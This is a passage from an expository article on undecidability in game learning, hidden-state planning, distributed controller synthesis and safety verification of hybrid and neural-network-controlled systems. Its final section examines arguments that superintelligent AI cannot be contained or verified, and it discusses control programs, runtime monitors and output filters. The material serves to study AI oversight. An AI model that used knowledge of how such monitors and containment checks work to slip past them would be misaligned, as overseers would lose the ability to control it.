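The next step turns quantities into shares. Let y₁ = m/(1 + m) and y₂ = 1/(1 + m), which add up to 1. These shares follow the replicator dynamics of a two-strategy game, apart from a change of speed that does not affect which regions the path reaches. In this game, strategy 1 earns −2 against itself and 2 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 always earns 0. The rest point x = 1 becomes the point where each strategy has a share of 1/2.

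Andrade and colleagues need at most about 1.25 × 10^17 strategies for the flow on the sphere, a bound they say is probably loose. In the resulting game, a program halts if and only if the players' strategies eventually enter a certain region. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether learning ever reaches a given region.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of reachability, which is undecidable. This conclusion does not follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. A proof would need, for each program, a game in which learning converges to an equilibrium exactly when that program halts.

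The theorem about reachability depends on unlimited time and, as with Moore's maps, on infinite precision, but not on hidden information. It also assumes continuous adjustment, whereas learning algorithms work in steps. The usual stepwise version, multiplicative weights, multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that depends on its latest payoff. The distance between the algorithm's path and the continuous one can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Andrade and colleagues could therefore show only that, for any fixed k, the algorithm can simulate k steps of a Turing machine if its step size is small enough. They left open whether multiplicative weights is Turing complete.

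Noise makes some long-run questions easier here too. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) studied replicator dynamics with small random disturbances. They draw an arrow from one combination of strategies to another if a single player can make the switch without doing worse. A "sink equilibrium" is a set of combinations that are all linked by arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. If play starts from definite strategies rather than random mixtures, an algorithm can efficiently compute the probability of ending in each sink as the noise tends to zero. For other starting points, Hakim and colleagues rely on simulations.

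### Planning with a hidden state

Early research on automated planning assumed that an agent has complete and correct information, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) recall in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. The standard model without this assumption is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finitely many states, actions and observations. Each action changes the state at random, with known probabilities, and gives the agent an observation that may reveal little about the new state. So the agent can only keep a "belief", the probability of being in each state.

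In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They adapted an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that change state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. An agent that receives no useful observations has to choose its actions in advance, so its plan is a string of symbols. A good enough plan therefore exists exactly when the automaton accepts some string with a probability above the threshold.

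Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved the automaton question undecidable in 1969, by a reduction from the Post correspondence problem. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, gives a modern version of this reduction. Each block becomes an input symbol, and the automaton's probabilities keep track of the strings v and w that the blocks spell on the top and bottom lines. Rote writes these strings as decimal digits, with 11 for a and 12 for b, and arranges for the acceptance probability to lie above or below 1/7 according to the sign of

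10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This expression is positive if v = w and negative otherwise.

The blocks a/ab and ba/a from the first section illustrate this. The first block alone gives v = 11 and w = 1112. The squared difference, 0.00000144, is larger than the other term, about 0.00000101, so the result is negative. Both blocks together give 111211 on each line, so the squared difference is zero and the result is positive. But the acceptance probability exceeds 1/7 by only about 7 × 10^(−20), ignoring a final adjustment that excludes the empty string. Rote proves that the problem remains undecidable for a single automaton with seven states, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary.

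### Checking a computation with coins

Although the margin is tiny, the difficulty remains even if we ask only for an approximate answer. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved this in 1989 using two-counter machines. Lipton (2009) explains in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* that randomness turns a weak kind of machine into one that can compute anything computable.

In a simplified version of their argument, the plan is a supposed halting run of a two-counter machine, repeated many times, with each counter value written as a row of marks. The automaton has to check that each row has the right length, but it has too few states to count the marks, so it compares rows by tossing coins, an idea that Condon and Lipton took from Rūsiņš Freivalds.

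Suppose two rows that should be equal have m and n marks, and a biased coin lands heads with probability p. The automaton watches for two kinds of rare event:

- An "equal" event occurs if it tosses the coin once for every mark in both rows and gets only heads. The probability is p^(m+n).
- An "unequal" event occurs if it picks one row at random, tosses the coin twice for every mark in that row and gets only heads. The probability is (p^(2m) + p^(2n))/2.

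If m = n, the two events are equally likely. If the rows differ by even one mark and p is 1/100, the "unequal" event is about 50 times as likely as the other.

To test a whole run, the automaton counts only the repetitions in which every comparison produced an "equal" event or every comparison produced an "unequal" one. Such repetitions are extremely rare, but the plan can be as long as necessary. After ten such repetitions, the automaton rejects if all ten were "unequal". It rejects a correct run about once in 1,024 attempts. If every repetition contains a mistake, as every supposed halting run must when the machine never halts, it rejects at least about 82% of the time.

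The best success probability is therefore above 99% if the machine halts and below 20% if it does not. Consequently, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, no algorithm can always tell whether the best chance of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two must be true. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) extends this kind of undecidability to games in which two players act on a hidden state.

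The proof assumes coins with exact probabilities, though it does not require the agent to distinguish nearly equal success probabilities. If the coin for one row landed heads slightly more often than the coin for the other, the automaton would wrongly classify long equal rows as unequal.

The undecidability depends on both hidden information and unlimited time. If the agent can see the state, an algorithm can compute the best chance of reaching a target in polynomial time. With a fixed number of steps, deciding whether a plan can earn a given reward is PSPACE-complete. If later rewards count for less, an algorithm can approximate the best total because distant rewards add little to it. For instance, if each step's reward is at most 1 and counts for 10% less than the one before, all the rewards after the first 100 steps add less than 0.0003. When the state is hidden, an algorithm can also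 approximate the best chance of avoiding a set of dangerous states forever, as Fijalkow and colleagues note, but not the best chance of reaching a target.

An agent can still find a good enough plan whenever one exists. An algorithm can try longer and longer plans, calculating each one's chance of success exactly, until it finds one whose chance is above the threshold. If no such plan exists, the search may run forever, as with the search for Eve's winning strategies in robot games.

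### When the state is regularly revealed

Since 2024, researchers have found several large classes of POMDP to which these undecidability results do not apply. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, trace the undecidability to information that the agent loses and never recovers. They start from a simple method that reduces a POMDP to a finite problem by recording which states are possible and ignoring their probabilities.

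Listing the possible states without their probabilities usually discards too much. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 1/2 at each step and shows no sign of it. From the first step onwards, the list of possible states is always "working or broken". The chance that the machine still works after n steps is 2^(−n), so it will eventually break with probability 1, but the list does not show this.

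The problem goes away if the agent keeps learning the exact state, because when only one state is possible, its probability is 1 and the list contains everything the agent could know. In a "strongly revealing" POMDP, every change of state has some chance of showing the agent the new state. For these systems, Belly and colleagues can decide from the lists alone whether a strategy has probability 1 of meeting a long-run requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

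*Revealing POMDPs*, by Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), showed that an algorithm can also approximate the best probability of meeting such a requirement. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, by Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), studies long-run average reward. Its proof compares two copies of the system that start from different beliefs within a region where the agent can stay forever. Once the second copy reaches a state that the first has revealed, both can continue in the same way, so their early differences do not affect the long-run average.

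| Question | Any POMDP | Strongly revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | In EXPTIME |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | In EXPTIME |
| Approximately what is the best probability? | Undecidable | In EXPTIME |
| Approximately what is the best long-run average reward? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie apply their theorem to unreliable sensors that report either the exact value or nothing. A sensor that is always slightly wrong does not fit this description, because it may never reveal the state.

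Revelations can also be too rare to be useful in practice. Under a weaker condition that Belly and colleagues study, the agent learns the exact state infinitely often with probability 1, whatever it does. With ten states and no transition less likely than 1/10, they guarantee a revelation within 1,023 steps only with a probability of at least 10^(−1,023). They also show that revelation does not make two-player games with partial information decidable.

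Fijalkow and colleagues instead study "posterior-deterministic" POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The agent may never learn the exact state, but once it does, it can always keep track of it. One example is a version of a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for hints before opening one. The tiger does not move, so the hints accumulate. If each hint is right 85% of the time, three more hints for the left door than for the right make it more than 99% likely that the tiger is behind the left door. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a target in every posterior-deterministic POMDP.

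The class also covers an agent that sees its surroundings but does not know which of several fixed sets of rules governs them, such as a doctor treating a patient whose type of illness is unknown. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) shows that a closely related class of POMDPs can be translated into problems of this kind, though the resulting problems may be exponentially larger.

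### Components that cannot see one another

An engineer may want to construct a controller automatically from a description of what it should do. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied this problem for several components that work together, each a finite-state program that sees only its own inputs. They asked whether there are programs that jointly meet a given requirement, whatever inputs the environment sends. They proved that this is undecidable even for two components that each receive signals from the environment but cannot communicate with each other.

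The idea of the proof is to make the components simulate a Turing machine while checking each other. Whenever the environment prompts a component, it has to write out a configuration of the machine, one cell at a time. The requirement has four parts:

1. Each component's first answer is the machine's starting configuration.
2. If both components have had the same number of prompts, their current answers are the same.
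3. If the first component is exactly one prompt ahead, its answer is the configuration that follows the other's.
4. A component that receives prompts forever eventually writes a halting configuration.

The second and third parts apply only while the first component has stayed level with the second or one prompt ahead, so checking them takes only a finite memory. But neither component has access to the other's prompt count. To meet the requirements for every order of prompts, each must therefore answer its n-th prompt with the machine's true n-th configuration. If the machine halts, two finite programs can do this by storing its run and then repeating the last configuration. If it never halts, no programs can meet the fourth part. Suitable programs therefore exist if and only if the machine halts.

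If the two components had access to each other's prompts, they could coordinate false answers. The result therefore depends on hidden information. It also depends on unlimited time, because the machine may take any number of steps to halt. It does not require infinite precision, since all signals are discrete and each component has finitely many states.

With a single component, the problem is decidable. It is also decidable for several components in a chain where information flows in one direction (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001, *Synthesizing Distributed Systems*), but the time required grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. More generally, the problem is decidable if, for any two components, one has all the information that the other has, and it becomes undecidable when two components each have information that the other lacks.

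As in planning, an engineer can find suitable programs whenever they exist by trying larger and larger ones, because an algorithm can check any finite candidate. If the engineer limits the size of the programs, the search always ends, but if it fails, the engineer learns only that no programs within the limit work.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a limit on prediction that does not involve computability. They considered players who try to learn each other's behaviour from past actions and always choose the best action given their predictions. In some games, at least one player must keep making bad predictions, whatever learning methods the players use.

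Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly show heads or tails at the same moment. Alice wants the sides to match, and Bob wants them to differ. Before the first round, each player's payoffs change slightly at random, and each player sees only their own. In every round, each player uses past play to estimate the probability that the other will show heads.

If Alice and Bob care only about the next round, then with probability 1 each always has a single best action. Alice is indifferent between heads and tails only if her estimate equals one exact number, such as 0.503, which depends on her payoffs. The possible records of play can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and each leads to one estimate. Her payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, so with probability 1 the exact number is not among those estimates. The same argument applies to Bob.

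If both show heads, Bob must have put the probability of Alice showing heads at no more than about 1/2, since otherwise he would have shown tails. But Alice was certain to show heads, given her payoffs and her estimate. If they show different sides, Alice has made the same kind of mistake about Bob. So in every round, at least one player's estimate of the other is wrong by about 1/2.

Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. Each player has to act while learning, and the other sees the action and may change what they do next because of it.

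The theorem holds even if the players have unlimited computing power, and being able to solve the halting problem would not help them. Player I in Rabin's game can learn to exploit a program that never changes, but here each player's choices depend on predictions about the other. The result requires that the players not know each other's payoffs. The continuous range of payoffs matters only because it rules out exact ties. The result does not require unlimited time, because in the simple version at least one player predicts wrongly in every round.

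If Alice and Bob knew that their payoffs were unchanged, both could toss fair coins and correctly predict a probability of 1/2. Players who share an interest, such as drivers choosing a side of the road, can also learn to predict each other. Foster and Young showed in *Learning, hypothesis testing, and Nash equilibrium* (2003) that slightly relaxing perfect rationality also lets players learn to predict each other. Each player forms a theory of the opponent, tests it against recent play, and replaces it when it fails. The players choose actions that are nearly, but not always exactly, the best. They spend most of the time close to an equilibrium, even though they know nothing about each other's payoffs.

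## How moving systems are verified despite undecidability

To show that a car or a drone is safe, an engineer has to determine whether it can ever get from one of its possible starting states into an unsafe region. This reachability question is undecidable for many classes of hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with switching, but verification tools still prove many individual systems safe.

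A verification tool is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe or a safe system as unsafe. No sound tool can give one of these two answers for every system in an undecidable class, because it would then decide the class. It must therefore answer "unknown" or run forever on infinitely many of these systems, but a better tool may still determine whether any particular one is safe.

### Restricting the motion

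Some classes of systems are simple enough to be decidable. In a system with piecewise constant velocity, flat-sided regions divide the space, and a point moves at a fixed velocity within each region, so its path is straight except where it bends at the borders. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, in *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, proved that reachability is decidable for these systems in the plane and undecidable in three or more dimensions.

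A follow-up paper, Asarin and Maler, in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, gives a planar example with four regions:

| Region | Velocity |
|---|---|
| x > 0, y ≥ 0 | (−1, 1/2) |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | (−1, −1) |
| x < 0, y ≤ 0 | (1, −1) |
| x ≥ 0, y < 0 | (1, 1) |

A point that starts at (1, 0) passes through (0, 1/2), (−1/2, 0) and (0, −1/2), then returns to the horizontal axis at (1/2, 0). Each lap halves its distance from the centre. We only need to follow it for two laps to find out whether it ever reaches (0.3, 0). It never does, because those laps end at 1/2 and 1/4 on the axis, and every later lap ends closer to the centre.

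This reasoning works for all such systems in the plane because a path cannot cross itself, so each lap of a spiral confines the laps that follow. *Low Dimensional Hybrid Systems* (Asarin, Mysore and colleagues, 2011) explains that a path that keeps moving around the plane can only spiral inwards, spiral outwards or settle into a cycle. Its position on each border has the form ax + b, where x is its position on the previous border, so an algorithm can calculate where a spiral leads. Asarin, Schneider and Yovine extended the method to planar systems in which the velocity in each region is not completely fixed.

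In three dimensions, a path can pass over or under its earlier course. Asarin and Maler describe how such a path simulates a Turing machine. Two fractions encode the two halves of the tape, as in Moore's maps. Some regions halve a fraction to add a symbol, others double it to remove one, and the third dimension lets the path return to whichever region carries out the next instruction. The planar billiard of Miranda and Ramos can compute in two dimensions because its path can cross itself, since the particle's velocity at a point depends on the direction it came from.

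The boundary between decidable and undecidable systems is not fully known. If a point moving in the plane may also jump by a fixed amount when it reaches a border, reachability is at least as hard as a problem about functions of one variable. The problem is to decide whether repeatedly applying a given function made of finitely many linear pieces ever takes one given number to another. When Asarin, Mysore and colleagues wrote, nobody had an algorithm for this problem, even for functions with two pieces.

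Other restrictions make reachability decidable in any number of dimensions. In a rectangular automaton, each variable changes at a rate within a set range, which can change when the system switches modes. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) give the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They prove that reachability can be decided with memory polynomial in the size of the system's description if the rules never compare two variables with different ranges of rates and a variable gets a new value whenever its range changes.

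The second condition is restrictive because the water level does not jump when a valve turns. A tank still meets the condition if its valve turns only at exact levels, such as 10 and 30 centimetres, because the "new" value can then be the level the water has already reached. A tank whose valve follows a timetable does not meet it, because the water may be at any level when the valve turns.

Without these conditions, the problem quickly becomes undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues used two-counter machines to show that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can be paused, to a finite machine with ordinary clocks is enough to make it undecidable. In the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Mitra concludes that safety cannot be verified automatically for rectangular automata. This is true of the class as a whole, but it does not prevent a tool from verifying many of its members.

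### Limiting the time

An engineer can also limit the question to whether the system is safe for the next few seconds. This is easy to answer for a map applied to an exactly known starting point, as we saw with Moore's maps.

In continuous time, however, a limit on time does not always limit the number of switches. In the four-region example, the first lap takes 2.5 units of time and each later lap takes half as long as the one before, so the point completes infinitely many laps and reaches the centre at time 5.

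Asarin and Maler used this effect to build a system that simulates a program for one unit of time, shrinks everything by half, continues the simulation for half a unit, and keeps halving both size and time. Within a fixed time, the point reaches one place if the program halts and another if it runs forever. Reachability can therefore be undecidable even with a time limit, although this system, like Moore's maps, needs unlimited precision.

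A digital controller avoids this problem if it acts at regular intervals. If it chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, it makes 50 choices in 5 seconds. However, a proof limited to 5 seconds does not cover what happens afterward.

### Enclosing all reachable states

Even over a short time, the set of states that a system can reach may have a complicated shape. Verification tools therefore calculate a simpler, larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The system is safe if this larger set does not touch the unsafe region. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist only of states that the system never reaches.

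Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and changes at the rate

dx/dt = −x + u,

where u can vary in any way between −0.5 and 0.5, and the value x = 2 is unsafe. If we approximate the motion in steps of 0.1, each step replaces x with

x − 0.1x + 0.1u.

A crude tool might calculate the range of each term separately and add the ranges. This puts x between −1.15 and 1.15 after one step, and between −1.315 and 1.315 after two. After six steps, the range extends to about 2.16, so it includes the unsafe value. The range grows because the tool treats x and −0.1x as independent, although they always have opposite signs. If the tool first combines them into 0.9x, the range shrinks to ±0.95, then to ±0.905, and approaches ±0.5.

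Practical tools use more elaborate descriptions of sets to track such connections between quantities. They can also divide the starting set into smaller boxes and enclose the paths from each box separately. This usually gives tighter enclosures, but the number of boxes grows quickly. Halving the range of each of 12 coordinates produces 4,096 boxes.

To show that a system is unsafe, a tool needs an actual path into the unsafe region. For example, CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random paths. If one of them breaks the safety requirement, CORA calculates a set guaranteed to contain the true path, because the violation might come only from numerical error in the simulation.

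### Barrier certificates

An enclosure calculated step by step accumulates errors. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, notes that tools that track a controller and its surroundings together in this way cannot give guarantees for unlimited time.

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed looking for a function of the state whose zero level separates every possible path from the unsafe region. In a simple version, a barrier certificate is a smooth function B that meets three conditions:

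1. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero, it decreases as the system moves.

To reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out.

For the system above, B = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. It is at most 0 for every starting value between −1 and 1, and it equals 3 at the unsafe value x = 2. As x changes, x² changes at the rate

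2x(−x + u) = −2x² + 2xu.

When x² = 1, the first term is −2 and the second is at most 1, because u is between −0.5 and 0.5. So x² decreases at a rate of at least 1, and x can never leave the interval from −1 to 1. This calculation covers all future time and every way u might vary, without computing any paths.

A system may still be safe if a candidate certificate fails. Suppose u can be anything between −1.5 and 1.5. At x = 1, x² can now increase at a rate of 1, so x² − 1 is no longer a certificate. But x² − 3.24 is one, because when x = 1.8 or −1.8, x² changes at a rate of at most −6.48 + 5.4 = −1.08. So x can leave its starting interval, but it stays between −1.8 and 1.8.

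When the system moves partly at random, a similar function can give an upper limit on the probability that it ever becomes unsafe, as *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* shows.

Barrier certificates cannot settle every case either. Some three-dimensional systems simulate Turing machines, and we can call such a system unsafe if its machine halts. If every safe system of this type had a certificate that an algorithm could check, an algorithm could confirm every case of non-halting by trying all possible certificates in turn. No algorithm can do this, so for any kind of certificate that an algorithm can check, some of these systems are safe but have no certificate of that kind.

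Finding a certificate can be difficult even when one exists. A standard method searches for polynomial certificates, but according to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), it works only for systems whose equations are polynomial. Researchers therefore also train neural networks to serve as certificates, usually on sample states. They then have to check that the network meets the conditions everywhere else.

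*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods for this check rely on solvers whose running time grows exponentially, so they scale poorly to deep networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a method that trains on whole sets of states instead of samples, so training and checking happen together.

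### Switching to a safe controller

Engineers can sometimes use a controller they cannot verify by pairing it with a simpler, verified one. In the Simplex architecture, the unverified "advanced" controller normally runs the system, and the verified "baseline" controller takes over when a safety violation is imminent. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates to find the states from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe.

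Suppose that an advanced controller can set u anywhere between −3 and 3 in the earlier example. If it held u at 3, x would rise past 2. The baseline controller sets u = 0, which always brings x closer to 0. A monitor measures x every 0.1 units of time and gives control to the baseline if x is 1.8 or more, or −1.8 or less. If x is just below 1.8 at one measurement, the advanced controller can raise it to at most

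3 − 1.2e^(−0.1) ≈ 1.91

before the next one. The baseline then takes over, and x falls. The system is safe whatever the advanced controller does, so nobody has to predict its behaviour.

This approach works only if a safe action is still available when the monitor intervenes. A car can often brake to a halt, but an airplane cannot stop in mid-air. A cautious monitor may interrupt the advanced controller when nothing would have gone wrong. The calculation above also depends on accurate measurements and on knowing how fast x can change.

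A monitor can also check a certificate that nobody has fully verified. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural certificate only in the region the system could reach soon. The method does not require knowledge of how the controller works. Checking this small region takes much less work than checking the whole state space, but each check guarantees safety only for a limited time ahead.

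### Systems steered by neural networks

Neural networks make verification harder because even a small network can combine its inputs in a very large number of ways. Checking a network by itself is NP-complete, and when the network is a controller, its outputs also change its later inputs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of a yearly comparison of tools for this problem. Four tools were tested on 12 benchmark systems, and every requirement covered only a limited time.

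The table below shows results from three of the tools. Times in the last three columns are how long each tool took to prove that the system met its requirement.

| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Vehicle steering to a goal | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
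| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, verified the car in 0.12 seconds, though it used a slightly different model of the controller. The tools also found real failures. Three of them took at most seven seconds to show that the controller of a simple model aeroplane with 12 state variables can break its requirement within two seconds of flight.

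The "unknown" results in the table come from loose enclosures and do not show that the questions are undecidable. For the double pendulum and the quadrotor, another tool found a proof. JuliaReach could also verify the quadrotor when the range of its starting positions and velocities was a hundred times smaller.

No tool verified the spacecraft for all its starting states. Its simulated paths looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, a speed limit that rises steadily with the distance to the other craft. The requirement is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of two squares. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft meets the requirement when the range of starting velocities is halved.

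How engineers train a controller can affect verification time more than which tool they use. One benchmark has two networks of the same size that steer a robot past an obstacle for six seconds. Researchers trained the first in the ordinary way and the second on whole sets of possible states, to make it less sensitive to small changes. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second.

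The networks in these tests are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the results have hardly changed since 2025, apart from some faster running times. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett say in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that the best tools cannot yet handle the networks and motions that autonomous machines need. Their method treats the controller and the moving system as one large calculation over all time steps. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by dividing a range of states or by handling the cases where a particular neuron is on or off separately. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but their guarantees still cover only a fixed number of steps.

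Engineers can guarantee safety for unlimited time if they analyze the network separately from the motion. The barrier certificate x² − 1 relies only on u staying between −0.5 and 0.5, so any neural network that keeps u in this range whenever x is between −1 and 1 is safe forever. A tool can check this condition without following any paths. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE that uses the same idea. Engineers prove that a set of control actions is safe for all time, then check that the network always chooses from this set. The method's developers demonstrated it on systems that help aircraft avoid collisions.

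All these proofs concern a mathematical model, and a small change to the model can reverse the result. In one benchmark, a neural network has to bring a pendulum into a certain range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the network succeeds when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. In immrax's model, the same network adjusts its action continuously, and the pendulum arrives too late from some starting positions.

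## What the theorems do and do not show about verifying AI agents

The verification tools in the previous section work on cars, pendulums and aircraft whose equations of motion engineers can write down. Several researchers argue that no such method can work for a sufficiently capable AI system, because it is undecidable whether the system is safe. Most of their theorems are correct, but they concern every program or every input in a large class, so a conclusion about one particular system requires a further step.

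### Harm and the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made this argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The article appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and attracted wide press coverage.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" describes a superintelligence as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world through its output. To contain it, a control program must stop R whenever running it on D would harm humans, and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore has to decide, for every R and D, whether running R on D would harm humans.

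Their proof that no algorithm can do this resembles the reduction for printing "done" in the first section. Given any Turing machine T and input I, they build a program that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then performs a harmful action. The program causes harm if and only if T halts on I, so an algorithm that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its inputs include every program such a machine can run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. The proof also needs a precise definition of harm.

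The theorem holds even for a single program that reads T and I as its input, just as Moore's map stays the same while the starting point varies. It can therefore apply when engineers verify one system at a time, because that system may face infinitely many inputs.

The step from the theorem to superintelligence is weaker. A system may be able to run every program and have a harmful operation in its language, yet never use it. Suppose an assistant simulates any Turing machine on request, but a fixed outer program never passes a harmful command to the outside world. This assistant satisfies all the assumptions but does no harm on any input.

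The definition of containment is also strict, because the control program must never stop a harmless run. Without that requirement, containment is easy, since the program can refuse to run anything. The theorem does not show how much useful work a cautious control program could allow, which is what an engineer would need to know.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, we must accept a small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. But a checker that may answer "unknown" can avoid all errors, as the sound tools in the previous section do.

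### Alignment as a property of programs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. Their peer-reviewed article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, appeared in *Scientific Reports*. They distinguish outer alignment, the problem of writing down the right objective, from inner alignment, which is whether the system follows the objective it was given.

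They assume that someone has already solved the first problem. A computable "judge" J(i, o) returns 1 if the output o is acceptable for the input i, and 0 if it is not. A system M is then aligned if

J(i, M(i)) = 1

for every input i. Some programs have this property and others lack it, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues do not conclude that alignment is impossible to verify. They argue that designers should build it into a system from the start instead of trying to establish it afterwards.

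*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) makes a stronger claim, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. If a system can run every program, some questions about its behaviour are undecidable over all its inputs, but others can be easy to answer, as the assistant with the fixed outer program shows.

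### Choosing a system that comes with a proof

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it adds two numbers. *Design implement and verify*, an online essay, points out that the usual argument against verifying alignment "proves too much", because it would also stop us from verifying that a program adds two numbers. Yet we can prove that the four-state adding machine in the first section adds correctly on all of its infinitely many inputs. To add n and m, the machine starts with n + 1 ones and m + 1 ones, separated by a gap. It erases a 1, writes a 1 in the gap and erases another 1, which leaves n + m + 1 ones, the code for n + m.

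An engineer who needs an adding program writes one that they can show to be correct, rather than picking a program at random and checking whether it adds. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this with mathematics, where Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

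Some programming languages enforce this approach. A reply in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the examples of Idris and Coq, whose type systems accept only programs that halt. These type systems also reject some programs that would halt, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary, so a system could solve them without running arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also run any program, but we do not call people unpredictable in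 principle for that reason.

CSER is right about the logic, since even in a Turing-complete language many programs are easy to verify. But this does not show that anyone can build a very capable system that is easy to verify. CSER accepts that complex programs may have consequences that are hard to predict in practice, and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

Alfonseca and colleagues also pointed to the five-state Turing machines described in the first section. At the time, about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Researchers have since settled every case. They took more than thirty years to prove that the record set in 1989 could not be beaten, even though these machines are far simpler than any AI system. Verifying a system that was not designed to be verified may therefore be hopeless in practice, even if a proof exists.

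### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that have a proven property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them will have the property.

Their main example is halting. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations. If its input has L bits, a program can check its output for each of the 2^L possible inputs, so alignment is decidable. This check is rarely practical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10^236 possible inputs.

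A filter takes much less work. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default answer known to be acceptable. Every answer then satisfies the judge, and nobody has to understand how the network works. The drawbacks are that the judge has to run every time and that the default answers may be useless.

Loops make halting less certain. A language model produces tokens, which are small pieces of text, until it produces one that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that it will, so developers set a maximum length. An agent may call the model repeatedly, using each result to decide what to do next, so it needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

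They also suggest giving the system an objective that penalises time:

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt),

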